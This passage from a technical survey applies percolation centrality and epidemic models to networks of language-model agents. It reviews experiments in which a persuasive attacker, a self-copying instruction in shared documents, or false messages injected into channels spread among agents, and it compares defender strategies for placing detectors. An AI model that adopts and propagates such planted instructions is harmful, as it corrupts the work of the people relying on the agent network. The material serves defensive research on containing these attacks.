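In the thirteen-agent network with one infected worker as the source, the workers in the other two teams are farthest away and have totals of 0. Each adds 1 to its lead's total, so those two leads have 3 each. Each of those leads adds 1 + 3 to the coordinator's total, which is 8. The infected worker's own lead gets 1 + 8 from the coordinator and 1 from each of the other two workers in its team, for a total of 11. Dividing by 11 gives the earlier scores of 0.273 for the other two leads, 0.727 for the coordinator and 1 for the infected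 worker's lead.

With n agents and m edges, each search takes time proportional to m, so the whole calculation takes time proportional to nm. For 1,000 agents with ten readers each, that is 10 million steps, compared with a billion for the direct method. In 2001, Brandes scored a network of 4,259 drug users and 61,693 links in 448 seconds, using less than 8 megabytes of memory. A modern computer can easily handle several hundred agents.

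A program can skip sources whose infection score is zero. If only one agent has a positive infection score, a single search from that agent gives the exact source-based scores of all the others.

Piraveenan and colleagues wrote that the source-destination variant could not be as fast, because Brandes's method doesn't keep track of targets, and that it would take time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Percolation Centrality Computation in Parallel*, Jana, Chandramouli and Kothapalli reduced this to nm, the number of nodes times the number of edges. They replaced the 1 credited for each target w with max(0, x_s − x_w), so that the credit already includes the target's weight when it moves back along the path.

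### Using NetworkX

The `percolation_centrality` function in NetworkX follows the four steps above. It takes the infection scores from an attribute on each node or from a separate dictionary, passed as `states`. The dictionary is safer because the function raises an error if an agent is missing from it, whereas an agent without the attribute counts as fully infected.

The function adds up every infection score in the dictionary, including those of agents no longer in the graph. If a retired agent still has an entry of 1 and the only other infected agent is a worker, every percolation centrality comes out at half its correct value.

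A third setting, `weight`, gives the edges different lengths, all of which must be greater than zero. A defender who wants busy channels to count for more could set each length to one divided by the number of messages on that channel. Using the number of messages itself would make busy channels long, and the function would route paths around them.

Giving each clean agent a tiny infection score, such as one in a million, avoids the division by zero that stops the function when exactly one agent is infected. In a small network, this barely changes the other agents' percolation centrality, and the infected agent's is roughly equal to its betweenness.

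### Sampling paths in very large networks

Running one search per agent becomes slow when there are hundreds of thousands of agents. De Lima and colleagues proposed estimating percolation centrality by sampling. Their method picks a source and a target at random, with every pair equally likely, then picks one shortest path between them. It adds the pair's weight to each node along the path and averages over many samples.

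This method fails when infection is rare. In a network of a million nodes with 50 infected, only one random pair in 20,000 starts at an infected node. A million samples would contain about 50 useful paths, and the rest would add nothing to any score. Cruciani and Pellegrina proved that in some networks of n nodes, the method needs on the order of n² samples, which makes it about as slow as the exact calculation.

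The earlier method's accuracy guarantee means little, because the extra division by n(n − 1) makes the scores so small that estimating zero for every node usually satisfies it.

Cruciani and Pellegrina's method, PERCIS, chooses each source and target with probability proportional to the source's infection score minus the target's, so it samples the pairs that matter more frequently than the others and never samples pairs with no positive difference. After sorting the scores once, the program can draw each pair quickly, even in a large network. It then searches from both ends to find a shortest path. Because the denominator of the formula leaves out the agent being scored, PERCIS applies a correction for each node on the path. This correction never exceeded 5% in the experiments. The program uses a first round of at least 1,000 samples to determine how many more it needs to keep every estimate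 within a chosen error, at a confidence level of 95% in the tests.

With the same number of samples, PERCIS's largest error was up to a hundred times smaller than that of uniform sampling. The hardest test added a chain of 50 nodes, half of them infected, with no path to the rest of the graph. On the largest network, uniform sampling returned zero for every node after a million samples, while PERCIS came very close to the exact scores.

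PERCIS was also far faster than exact calculation. With a million samples, it took 6.5 seconds on one large web graph and 18.3 seconds on another, while the exact method took 3,203 seconds and 86,914 seconds (about a day). Every node in these runs had a random infection score between 0 and 1, so the exact method had no clean sources to skip. If 50 nodes were fully infected and the rest were clean, it would need only 50 searches. Sampling therefore helps most when very many agents are under some suspicion, as they would be if a detector gave each one a probability of infection.

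The method does not solve the problem of the sole infected agent. Its guarantee requires that at least two of the remaining nodes have different infection scores, no matter which node is left out. If the only infected agent is left out, the remaining agents are all clean and have the same score.

### The refuted shortest-paths conjecture

Cruciani and Pellegrina argue, partly on theoretical grounds, that approximation is the only practical option for large networks. One way to calculate percolation centrality is to find the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes. According to the all-pairs shortest paths conjecture, no algorithm can do this for every weighted graph with n nodes in time n^(3−ε), for any fixed ε above zero.

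The conjecture is false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes time n^2.9995 when the edge lengths are integers of moderate size. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean. The method reduces the shortest-path problem to counting triangles in a graph, then calculates only the entries of a large matrix product needed for the count. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared later the same month.

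So, in theory, the conjecture is no longer a reason to think that exact percolation centrality must take cubic time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list betweenness among the problems that now have faster algorithms when shortest paths are unique, as they are in the thirteen-agent network. They do not list percolation centrality, so a faster algorithm for the general case would need its own proof.

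A narrower version of the argument still holds. In his 2024 paper, Cruciani applied the limit only to "combinatorial" algorithms, roughly those that don't use fast matrix multiplication. The new algorithm uses it, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams do not know whether a combinatorial one exists.

The lower exponent makes no practical difference to a defender. At a million nodes, reducing it from 3 to 2.9995 cuts the number of steps by 0.7%, and the paper describes the constants hidden by the notation as "enormous". Brandes's method is already faster than cubic on sparse networks. With a million agents and ten million edges, it needs 100,000 times fewer steps than a cubic algorithm, but that is still about ten trillion steps, so sampling remains useful at that size.

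## The agent as source, relay or detector of spread

An agent can start an outbreak, carry it from one part of the network to another, or be well placed to notice it. Percolation centrality measures only an agent's role as a carrier, so a defender who uses it to find the most dangerous starting point may protect the wrong agent.

### Three questions about one network

Epidemiologists separate the same three roles. Holme (2017), in *Three faces of node importance in network epidemiology*, defines them roughly as follows:

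- Source: if this node is infected first, how large is the outbreak on average? Finding the nodes that give the largest outbreak is called influence maximisation.
- Relay: how much smaller would the average outbreak be if this node could not be infected? This is the vaccination problem.
- Detector: how soon after an outbreak begins does the infection reach this node, where someone could notice it? This is sentinel surveillance.

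A one-way version of the thirteen-agent hierarchy shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose tasks go down from the coordinator to the leads and from the leads to the workers, and no reports come back up. The coordinator is the worst source, because only an outbreak that starts there can reach all twelve other agents. But it reads nobody's output, so it can neither relay an instruction nor detect one. The only relays are the leads. The agent that would see the most outbreaks is a worker, since it can receive an instruction that started at the coordinator or at its own lead, whereas a lead can receive only one that started at the coordinator. (The worker would see the coordinator's outbreaks one step later than the lead.)

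When messages pass both ways, the most important source, relay and detector coincide more often. Holme calculated all three exactly for every connected graph of three to seven nodes, nearly a thousand in total, using a model in which infected nodes infect their neighbours at one fixed rate and recover at another. The smallest graph in which they are three different nodes has seven nodes, and all three differ there only when an infected node has about a 62–64% chance of infecting a given neighbour before it recovers.

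Across all these graphs, the answers to the three questions agreed most when infection was weak. Most outbreaks then die out within a few steps, and a node's number of neighbours is the main factor in all three answers. When infection passes easily, the best node to vaccinate is one whose removal breaks the network into pieces, while the most harmful source tends to be close to all the other nodes. Holme found that the answers differed most between the source and relay questions.

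### The flow that percolation centrality assumes

Finding the agent whose compromise would spread harmful instructions furthest means comparing agents as sources. Piraveenan and colleagues did not design percolation centrality for this. They write that it can show which nodes to immunise first, and they contrast this with estimating the average outbreak size when the contagion starts at a specific node. For such estimates they refer readers to other methods, including Klemm and colleagues' "dynamical influence" and Bauer and Lizier's approximation, which counts walks through the network.

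Piraveenan and colleagues describe percolation centrality as a hybrid of two families of centrality that Borgatti and Everett distinguish in *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* (2006). Medial measures count the paths that pass through a node, and radial measures count those that start or end at it. The "hybrid" label seems a little generous, because every path that counts towards an agent's score passes through that agent. Percolation centrality accounts for how infected the sources are, but these are always other nodes.

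Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, argues that any centrality measure makes assumptions about what flows through the network and how. He classifies flows by the routes they can take and by how they move. A flow may be limited to shortest paths, to paths that don't revisit a node, or to trails that don't reuse a link, or it may follow any walk. It can move by transfer (the sender no longer has the thing), by copying to one neighbour after another, or by broadcast to all neighbours at once.

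Betweenness suits something like a parcel, which takes the shortest route from one address to another and is only ever in one place. A harmful instruction can be in several places at once, because the agent that passes it on still has it and several agents may read the same output. It can also take a longer route if the agents on the shortest one don't adopt it. Percolation centrality weights each route by where it starts, but still assumes that the instruction takes the shortest route and is in one place at a time.

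Borgatti's two basic questions about a node in a flow are how often traffic passes through it and how long things take to reach it. The first applies to a relay and the second to a detector. Neither covers how far something starting at the node would spread, so a defender needs a different kind of calculation for that.

### How far an outbreak spreads from each agent

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) uses the example of a company that gives free samples to a few people and hopes they will recommend the product to others. It defines the influence of a set of starting nodes as the expected number of active nodes when the process ends. In its independent cascade model, each newly active node gets a single chance to activate each inactive neighbour.

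Whether each edge transmits can be decided as the cascade unfolds or all at the start, without changing the probability of any outcome. So one can toss a biased coin for every edge in advance, keep the edges that succeed, and see which nodes the source can reach along them. Kempe and colleagues use this to prove their main result, and it also makes the thirteen-agent example easy to work out.

Assume that every exposed agent has the same uptake probability, q, and that infected agents always pass the instruction on to their readers. The hierarchy has only one route between any two agents, so an agent d steps from the source becomes infected only if d hand-offs in a row succeed, which has probability q^d. The outbreak size, the expected number of further agents infected, is the sum of these probabilities.

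The coordinator has three leads one step away and nine workers two steps away. A lead has four agents one step away (its workers and the coordinator), two leads at two steps and six workers at three. A worker has its lead at one step, the coordinator and two teammates at two, two leads at three and six workers at four. This gives

$$S_{\text{coordinator}} = 3q + 9q^2$$

$$S_{\text{lead}} = 4q + 2q^2 + 6q^3$$

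$$S_{\text{worker}} = q + 3q^2 + 2q^3 + 6q^4$$

| Uptake probability q | Coordinator | Team lead | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 1/6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 1.88 |
| 0.9 | 9.99 | 9.59 | 8.72 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The difference between the coordinator and a lead factorises neatly:

$$S_{\text{coordinator}} - S_{\text{lead}} = q(1-q)(6q-1)$$

Below q = 1/6, a lead is the worst agent to have compromised, because it has four readers while the coordinator has three, and the instruction seldom spreads beyond those direct readers. Between 1/6 and 1, the coordinator is the worst because it is closer to the rest of the network. The shift Holme describes, from number of neighbours to overall position, therefore occurs here within a single network.

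Percolation centrality can't show the switch, because its formula contains no q.

The switch makes little difference, though. Below 1/6, a lead's outbreak is never more than 0.04 agents larger than the coordinator's, so a defender who always guarded the coordinator would lose very little. The larger error in this network is in the workers' scores. Their percolation centrality is 0 wherever the infection is, but at q = 0.9 an outbreak that starts at a worker infects 8.7 further agents on average, 87% as many as one that starts at the coordinator. Workers are also often the most likely entry points.

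In a network with loops, harmful instructions can reach an agent by several routes, so the simple sum no longer works. The defender can instead simulate the cascade many times from each agent and average the results. For one source at a time, this takes little compute even with hundreds of agents, but a realistic value of q is hard to get.

### Several sources at once

An attacker may compromise more than one agent, for example by planting a document that several will read. The agents that would spread harmful instructions furthest individually are not necessarily the worst set of sources, because their outbreaks can reach the same agents.

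In the thirteen-agent example, the coordinator is the worst single source when q is above 1/6, but at every q between 0 and 1, two leads do more damage than any pair that includes the coordinator. At q = 0.5, two infected leads infect 4.69 further agents on average, while the coordinator paired with either a lead or a worker infects 4.00. The coordinator is next to both leads and would probably be infected anyway, so starting there as well adds little.

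Kempe and colleagues showed that finding the worst set of a given size is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large network. They also proved that a greedy method always gets at least about 63% of the best possible total, apart from a small error from estimating influence by simulation. The method picks the worst single source, then repeatedly adds the agent that increases the outbreak most. At q = 0.5 in the example, it picks the coordinator first and ends with 6.00 infected agents, counting the two sources. The best pair gives 6.69, so the greedy pair gets 90% of the best possible total.

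Rankings based only on the network's structure can come close to the greedy method. Erkol, Castellano and Radicchi (2019), in *Systematic comparison between methods for the detection of influential spreaders*, tested 16 such rankings on 100 real networks of 100 to 30,000 nodes. They used each ranking to choose sets of up to 5% of the nodes, simulated cascades from those sets, and compared the outbreaks with those from sets chosen by the greedy method. They did this with transmission probabilities at half the threshold for large outbreaks, at the threshold, and at twice the threshold.

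Adaptive degree, which recounts each node's links as it picks nodes, reached 96% of the greedy result at the threshold and was the best ranking below the threshold. Betweenness reached 94–95% at all three probabilities but was the best single ranking only at twice the threshold, where the methods hardly differed. Random sets always reached more than 60%.

Percolation centrality was not one of the 16 measures, and it would be an odd candidate because it needs an infection to be under way. The nearest available evidence is the result for betweenness. It suggests that a relay measure finds sources fairly well, but that the simpler method of counting links does as well or better unless the infection spreads easily.

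The agents that hold a network together can differ from those that would spread harmful instructions furthest if compromised. Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, tested a conjecture that the best nodes to remove are also the best nodes from which to start an outbreak. They compared the two sets on 51 real networks and found little overlap. Outbreaks started from the best nodes to remove were often smaller than those started from the same number of random nodes.

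The best spreaders also changed with the transmission probability. The sets at half the threshold and at the threshold were similar, but the set at twice the threshold was very different. Radicchi and Castellano conclude that no ranking based on structure alone can identify the best spreaders. This is compatible with Erkol and colleagues' 96%, because very different sets of nodes can produce outbreaks of nearly the same size. A defender can therefore use a structural ranking to estimate roughly how bad an outbreak could be, but can't rely on it to predict exactly which agents an attacker would choose.

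Both papers study many simultaneous sources in undirected networks. Neither shows that a good relay makes a poor single source, and in the thirteen-agent example the coordinator is both the best relay and the worst single source for most values of q.

Experiments with language models have also mostly varied the source. For example, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) moves an attacker between the hub and the periphery of a network, and Passaro and colleagues do something similar with committed minorities.

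### Where to watch for an outbreak

If every link runs both ways and q is the same everywhere, the best agent to watch is the one whose compromise would cause the largest outbreak. This is because harmful instructions are as likely to spread from one agent to another as in the opposite direction. The chance that an outbreak starting at a random other agent infects a given agent is therefore that agent's own outbreak size divided by 12. At q = 0.5, this is 31% for the coordinator, 27% for a lead and 16% for a worker.

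A monitor that checks everything an agent reads can detect the instruction whether or not the agent adopts it. Removing the uncertain adoption step divides these figures by q, which raises the coordinator's chance to 62.5% and a lead's to 54%.

Ranking agents by how quickly an outbreak reaches them gives the same order. If uptake is certain, an outbreak from a random other agent takes an average of 1.75 steps to reach the coordinator, 2.17 to reach a lead and 3.08 to reach a worker. If q is low, speed is harder to define because many outbreaks never arrive. Holme counts the time until an outbreak either reaches the monitored node or dies out. A low score can then mean that outbreaks near the node tend to die out, not that they would be detected. He also mentions an alternative that counts only the outbreaks that reach the node.

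*Objective measures for sentinel surveillance in network epidemiology* (2018) points out that the best set of monitors is usually not the ones that rank highest individually, because monitors should not be too close together. In the thirteen-agent example, the best places for three monitors are the three leads. If uptake is certain, every outbreak then starts at a monitored agent or reaches one in a single step. Moving one of these monitors to the coordinator, the best single detector, leaves three workers two steps from any monitor.

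### Choosing which agents to protect

Percolation centrality was built for the relay question, and Piraveenan and colleagues tested it on that question by simulating outbreaks on a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have very many links and most nodes have few. Each outbreak began at a random node, and infected nodes passed the infection to their neighbours with a fixed probability at each step.

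Once a chosen share of the nodes was infected, the program immunised a chosen share of the network and let the outbreak continue. It selected nodes to immunise by percolation centrality, betweenness, or hop distance, which is the number of links to the nearest infected node. Selecting by hop distance amounts to ring vaccination, which protects those next to the infection first.

The outcome was the number of further steps until the infection saturated the network, so higher is better. The program stopped any run that had not saturated 30 steps after the immunisation. With 14 levels of infection, 14 levels of immunisation, three rankings and five runs of each combination, this made 2,940 runs. Three of the combinations show the pattern:

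| Infected before intervention | Immunised | Percolation centrality | Betweenness | Hop distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 10.2 | 8.2 | 14.4 |
| 6% | 8% | 11.8 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 20% | 15% | 14.4 | 17.4 | 10.6 |

Isolating the neighbours of infected nodes works best early on, percolation centrality in the middle, and betweenness late. Piraveenan and colleagues explain that a ring of vaccinated nodes can contain a small outbreak if there are enough vaccines to complete the ring. Once the infection is widespread, or when vaccines are very scarce, the best option is to protect the core of the network.

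A single cell of the results is weak evidence. In the middle row, percolation centrality beats hop distance by a total of three steps over five runs, and hop distance wins in the neighbouring cells, with 7% and 9% immunised. The full set of 196 combinations is more convincing. Percolation centrality did best in 82 of them, betweenness in 62 and hop distance in 51, with one tie. Percolation centrality won only when 4–12% of nodes were infected. Hop distance won or tied every combination at 2% and 3%, and betweenness won every combination from 15% upwards.

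Percolation centrality did better than betweenness alone in 133 of the 154 combinations with up to 12% infected, so knowing where the infection is seems to help while the outbreak is small.

Late in the spread, with 25% of nodes infected and 15% immunised, the network lasted 22.6 steps when nodes were immunised by betweenness, but only 13.4 when they were immunised by percolation centrality. This gap is harder to explain, because percolation centrality converges on betweenness as infection spreads, so the two rankings should perform more and more alike. Protecting the core may explain why betweenness did well, but not why percolation centrality did so much worse.

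The design has other limits. The simulations measured delay, and slowing an outbreak doesn't necessarily reduce the final number of infected nodes. The 30-step cut-off also hides some of the advantage of the best strategies, mostly hop distance, since an average of 30.0 means that none of the five runs had saturated by then. The differences between rankings nearly disappeared on random networks, which lack large hubs. With 6% of nodes infected and 8% immunised, these networks took 4.52, 4.50 and 4.32 steps to saturate under the three rankings.

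Singer, Thompson and Bonsall (2022) ran an independent test that counted infections. In *Evaluating strategies for spatial allocation of vaccines based on risk and centrality*, they simulated epidemics that start in one region and spread through travel, with 10,000 simulations from each possible starting region. They compared betweenness with the random-walk version of percolation centrality, which also counts indirect routes, and with a strategy that vaccinates the regions most likely to be infected.

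The results depended on the network:

| Network | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Two grids of nine regions joined by one route | Highest risk first when spread was weak, centrality when it was strong |
| The same grids joined by four weaker routes, with two larger regions | Highest risk first in almost all cases |
| Air travel between 19 US cities | Random-walk percolation centrality best or very close to best throughout |
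| Commuting between 13 towns and cities in Northwest England | Highest risk first throughout |

Random-walk percolation centrality always beat betweenness on the grids with a single connecting route. Singer and colleagues conclude that vaccinating by centrality helps when a pathogen spreads fast or vaccines are scarce, but only in some networks. It never did better than vaccinating by risk in networks with many weak links between tightly connected clusters.

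In Singer and colleagues' 2013 simulations, vaccination always took place when only one region was infected, yet vaccinating by centrality still worked better than vaccinating a ring around the infection in some of them. The advantage of a ring therefore depends on whether it has a good chance of containing the outbreak, rather than on acting early in itself.

The same thing happens in the thirteen-agent example. Suppose one worker in the first team and one in the second are infected, and the defender can make one other agent immune, so that it neither adopts the instruction nor passes it on. Percolation centrality favours the coordinator here, while hop distance favours either of the two leads right next to the infection. The expected numbers of further infections are

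$$\text{coordinator immune: } 2q + 4q^2$$

$$\text{one of the two leads immune: } q + 3q^2 + q^3 + 3q^4$$

Protecting the coordinator is better than protecting a lead only if q is above about 0.74. At q = 0.9, protecting the coordinator leaves 5.0 further infections and protecting a lead leaves 6.0. At q = 0.5, the figures are 2.0 and 1.6. An instruction that often fails to take hold is unlikely to reach the coordinator, so it's better to cut off one of the two infected workers completely.

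Before an attack, if the instruction is equally likely to enter at any unprotected agent, percolation centrality averages out to betweenness and ranks the coordinator first. But when q is below about 0.185, protecting a lead leaves fewer expected infections than protecting the coordinator. For q between 1/6 and 0.185, the coordinator is the worst source while a lead is the best agent to protect, although the differences are tiny.

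So even on the relay question, percolation centrality ranks agents correctly when uptake is certain but can rank them wrongly when q is lower. A defender with a usable estimate of q and a network of a few dozen agents can avoid the problem by simulating the outbreak with each agent protected in turn. Singer and colleagues did this on the grids with one connecting route, trying every possible allocation for small numbers of vaccinated regions. The best of their three strategies generally came close to the optimum, but which one was best depended on how easily the infection spread.

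## What experiments with AI agents show about position and spread

No published study appears to have calculated percolation centrality for a network of language-model agents and compared the ranking with measured spread. The nearest evidence comes from five experiments that varied where an attack began or recorded which agents and channels it passed through. Most bear on how the starting point affects spread. Only one involves an instruction that copies itself from agent to agent, while the others study persuasion, false information or weak models.

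### Where a persuasive attacker starts

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, six agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and one of them argues for a wrong answer throughout. The experiment used six language models and 200 questions, half about common sense and half about choosing a software tool. Attack success is the share of the other five agents that switched from the right answer to a wrong one, on questions that all five got right without an attacker.

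Attack success averaged 0.65 when the attacker was the hub of a star network and 0.24 when it was one of the outer agents, or leaves. In a complete network, where every agent reads every other, the average was 0.33.

The paper predicted this order with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people change their opinions in groups. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its original opinion, its current opinion and the opinions it reads:

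$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here b_i(t) is the set of probabilities that agent i gives to the possible answers after round t, and s_i is its original opinion. The stubbornness γ_i is how strongly the agent holds to s_i, α_i is how much it resists changing its current opinion, and w_ij is the weight it gives to agent j.

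The attacker has γ = 1, so its opinion never moves. If the others share the same γ and α, each settles at a mixture of its original opinion, with weight 1 − ψ, and the average opinion of the agents it reads, with weight ψ:

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

If ψ is 0.5 and each agent gives equal weight to everyone it reads, an attacker at the hub supplies half of each leaf's final opinion, because the leaves read only the hub. An attacker at a leaf supplies an eighth of the hub's final opinion and a sixteenth of each other leaf's. In the complete network, the attacker supplies a sixth of every other agent's final opinion, because it is one of five agents that each of them reads.

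The model also fit the discussions well, accounting for 85–98% of the variation in the agents' stated probabilities, depending on the language model and the task. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it accounted for 77–97% of the variation in the last three.

The results would probably differ if one message were enough to convert an agent. In the cascade model of outbreak size, a hub with five leaves infects 5q of them on average. An attacker in the complete network also reaches five agents directly, and the ones it converts can infect the rest, so it should do at least as much damage as the hub. In the experiment it did half as much, presumably because each agent also received messages from four others that had started with the right answer. The paper's attacker can't rewrite another agent's instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about prompt injection.

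The choice of language model mattered at least as much as position. With one fixed set of personality prompts, average attack success across the three positions ranged from 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.49 for Ministral-3-14B.

A defender who used percolation centrality to find the most dangerous starting point in these experiments would get the order backwards. When the attacker is a leaf, the hub scores 1, yet the attack did the least harm from a leaf. When the attacker is the hub, it has no defined score and every leaf scores 0.

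Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, found an even larger gap between hub and leaf. They studied Byzantine fault tolerance, a system's ability to reach the right result when some members send wrong or conflicting information. Of their seven agents, the six they called malicious simply used a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, while the seventh used GPT-4o-mini.

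One task used harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the usual mistake is to refuse them. With a weak agent at the hub of a star network, 34.3% of final answers were right, compared with 94.3% when all the weak agents were leaves. On school mathematics, the figures were 74.3% and 87.1%.

Six of the seven agents are weak in both arrangements, and the one strong agent moves from a leaf to the hub. The comparison therefore shows how far good answers spread from a single source. Each percentage is based on only ten questions, or 70 answers, and the researchers picked questions on which the two models differed.

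In a later experiment in the same paper, agents adopted a neighbour's answer if a probe of the neighbour's internal activations indicated higher confidence than their own. In the star, all seven agents ended up right when the strong agent was the hub, and two of seven when it was a leaf. With 15 agents, the results were 15 and two. The correct answer reached only the strong agent's direct neighbours, so counting links predicts the result exactly.

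Zheng and colleagues also list a set-up closer to a test of a path-based measure. They place malicious agents in a random network at the nodes with the highest betweenness or closeness, or at those with the lowest centrality. They report no separate results for these placements.

### Hubs in a network of 10,000 agents

Passaro and colleagues studied the source question with many attackers at once. Their agents play the naming game, in which two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. Over many meetings, a population usually settles on one word. The researchers added committed agents that always say the other word, and found the smallest share of committed agents that made the population switch in at least half of 200 runs.

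Each agent follows a table, extracted from a real model, that gives the probability of each word for every possible memory of its last five meetings. Running 10,000 live language models would have cost too much. The tables came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The team tested 11 pairs of words in both directions for each model, which gives 88 results for each way of placing the committed agents.

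On the network with the largest hubs, the median share of agents that had to be committed was about 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the nodes with the fewest links. The order was the same in every condition, apart from ties.

Most of this difference seems to come from how often the committed agents attend meetings. If a link is chosen at random for each meeting, an agent with ten times as many links attends ten times as many meetings. The best-connected 2.5% of agents averaged 55 links each, compared with 8.6 for the whole network, so they held about 16% of all link ends. The third column below gives this share for each placement.

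| Placement of committed agents | Median share of agents needed | Approximate share of link ends they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Most links | 2.6% | 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% |

The same thing happens on a second network with much smaller hubs. The medians were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4% of agents, and each group holds about 13% of link ends. These shares are less equal for the means, partly because some conventions were extremely hard to overturn. But the medians suggest that the number of links is enough to explain the advantage of hubs, without counting shortest paths. The experiment can't settle this, since nodes with many links usually also have high betweenness in such networks.

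The 3% figure is also not an estimate of how many infected agents it takes to start an outbreak, because a convention spreads differently from a harmful instruction. The committed agents do not compromise other agents, and an ordinary agent changes its word only after enough meetings in which its partner uses a different one.

### Exposure and adoption

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tests an instruction that copies itself through shared documents. Its larger simulations use three communities of 30 assistants, with each community run once with each of four language models, for 12 runs in total. In each run, three assistants that were far apart in the network started with a document containing the instruction.

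By the end, the instruction had reached 90–100% of assistants running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77–97% of those running Kimi-K2.6, and 60–80% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna.

In 11 of the 12 runs, assistants whose documents had more readers tended to become infected earlier (rank correlations from −0.02 to −0.60). This suggests that widely read assistants would be good places to put detectors. But the simulation gave these assistants earlier and more frequent turns, and nearly all infected assistants adopted the instruction on or soon after their first turn, so the schedule may explain most of the pattern.

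Position had almost no effect on whether an assistant eventually adopted the instruction. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers adopted it (181 of 194), as did 92% of those with few (94 of 102). However, the outbreaks reached nearly every assistant, which left little room for a difference. A more resistant model might show one.

Of the 286 infected assistants that had not started with a seeded document, 256 (90%) were infected by the first document they read that was judged to be infected. This figure covers only assistants that became infected, so it isn't an estimate of the uptake probability. In the paper's smaller simulations, which estimate that probability more directly, a clean assistant that read an infected document adopted its goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

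Across the four models, assistants that had adopted the goal reproduced it in 69% of the documents they wrote. GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often as the other two. The uptake probability includes this step of passing the goal on, so it would be lower than the adoption rate.

Of the 42 assistants that never became infected, 25 had never read a document judged infected, although eight of those 25 had read documents that nobody had checked. The other 17 had read at least one such document without adopting the instruction, and 15 of them were running GPT-5.6 Luna. When assistants running the other three models escaped infection, it was therefore mostly because they had not been exposed.

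### Agents and documents that spread the most

Of the 318 assistants that became infected, 53% infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 12 and 16 others directly, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run, so the position of the source mattered a great deal.

Chance alone would produce part of this concentration. If transmission were random and each infected assistant infected 0.9 others on average, about 41% would infect nobody and the top fifth would cause about 53% of transmissions. Assistants infected near the end of a run also had little time to infect others, but among those infected by the thirtieth step, the top fifth still caused 62% of transmissions.

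The concentration of transmissions also depended on the model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others, and the top fifth of assistants caused 49% of transmissions, about what chance would produce. A widely read assistant spreads the instruction widely only if it keeps writing it into its documents.

Single documents could matter as much as agents. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a document written at the fifth step directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants they then infected made up 22 of the run's 30 infections.

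In another run, an assistant read its seeded document and did not adopt the instruction. Three other assistants later read the same document and became infected. They and the 22 assistants infected downstream of them made up 25 of that run's 28 infections. In a graph that contains only agents, the instruction appears to stop at the assistant that resisted. Adding a node for the document would show the routes that bypass that assistant.

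These counts don't settle the relay question. The researchers traced each infection to the last suspect document the assistant had read, which shows the route the instruction probably took. They did not rerun the simulation without that document or with that assistant immune. Each run had three seeded documents, so some of the 22 assistants might have been infected by another route.

Across the 36 smaller simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, whole-network measures such as density, average number of links and clustering had almost no correlation with the share of assistants infected (−0.05 to +0.07). This is weak evidence against centrality measures, because it doesn't compare one agent with another and because the simulations were built so that the seeded assistant could reach everyone.

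### Channels that change the outcome

Li and colleagues tested their ranking of channels in a main scenario where five agents with different roles decide customer-service cases, such as whether to approve a refund. The researchers replaced the messages in one channel at a time with false but relevant information and let the other agents continue as normal. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct final decision into a wrong one.

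MESA ranks channels by combining six graph features with two workflow tests. The graph features include edge betweenness and whether another route exists around the channel. Both workflow tests use ordinary tasks with no attack. The first test removes a channel and measures how far accuracy falls, and the second keeps the channel but replaces its messages with text that carries no information.

The table shows the share of successful attacks that entered through the highest-ranked channels.

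| Channels selected | Random choice | Graph features only | Graph features and workflow tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15.5% | 16.9% | 33.9% |
| Top 20% | 22.0% | 24.9% | 42.9% |

At 10%, even a perfect ranking based on the attack results would have covered only 39.6%. The full method therefore came fairly close to the best possible result, while the graph features did almost no better than a random choice. Edge betweenness is only one of the six features, so this does not test shortest-path measures on their own.

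The workflow tests helped because each customer-service agent holds different facts. In a software-engineering scenario where all agents could read the same specification, the full method beat random choice by only 1.2 percentage points.

Covering an attack may not stop it, so Li and colleagues also placed real detectors on some channels. The detector checks whether a message agrees with the receiver's other evidence and withholds the message if it doesn't. This test bears on the relay question because it measures how much the harm falls when the defender protects part of the network.

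Detectors on the top 20% of channels prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for detectors placed at random and 34.0% for detectors on every channel. Targeted placement was therefore nearly as effective as full coverage, but neither prevented most attacks. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 21–44% for targeted placement and 0–29% for random placement. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 93.3% with targeted detectors and 90.9% with detectors on every channel, because each extra detector can withhold harmless messages.

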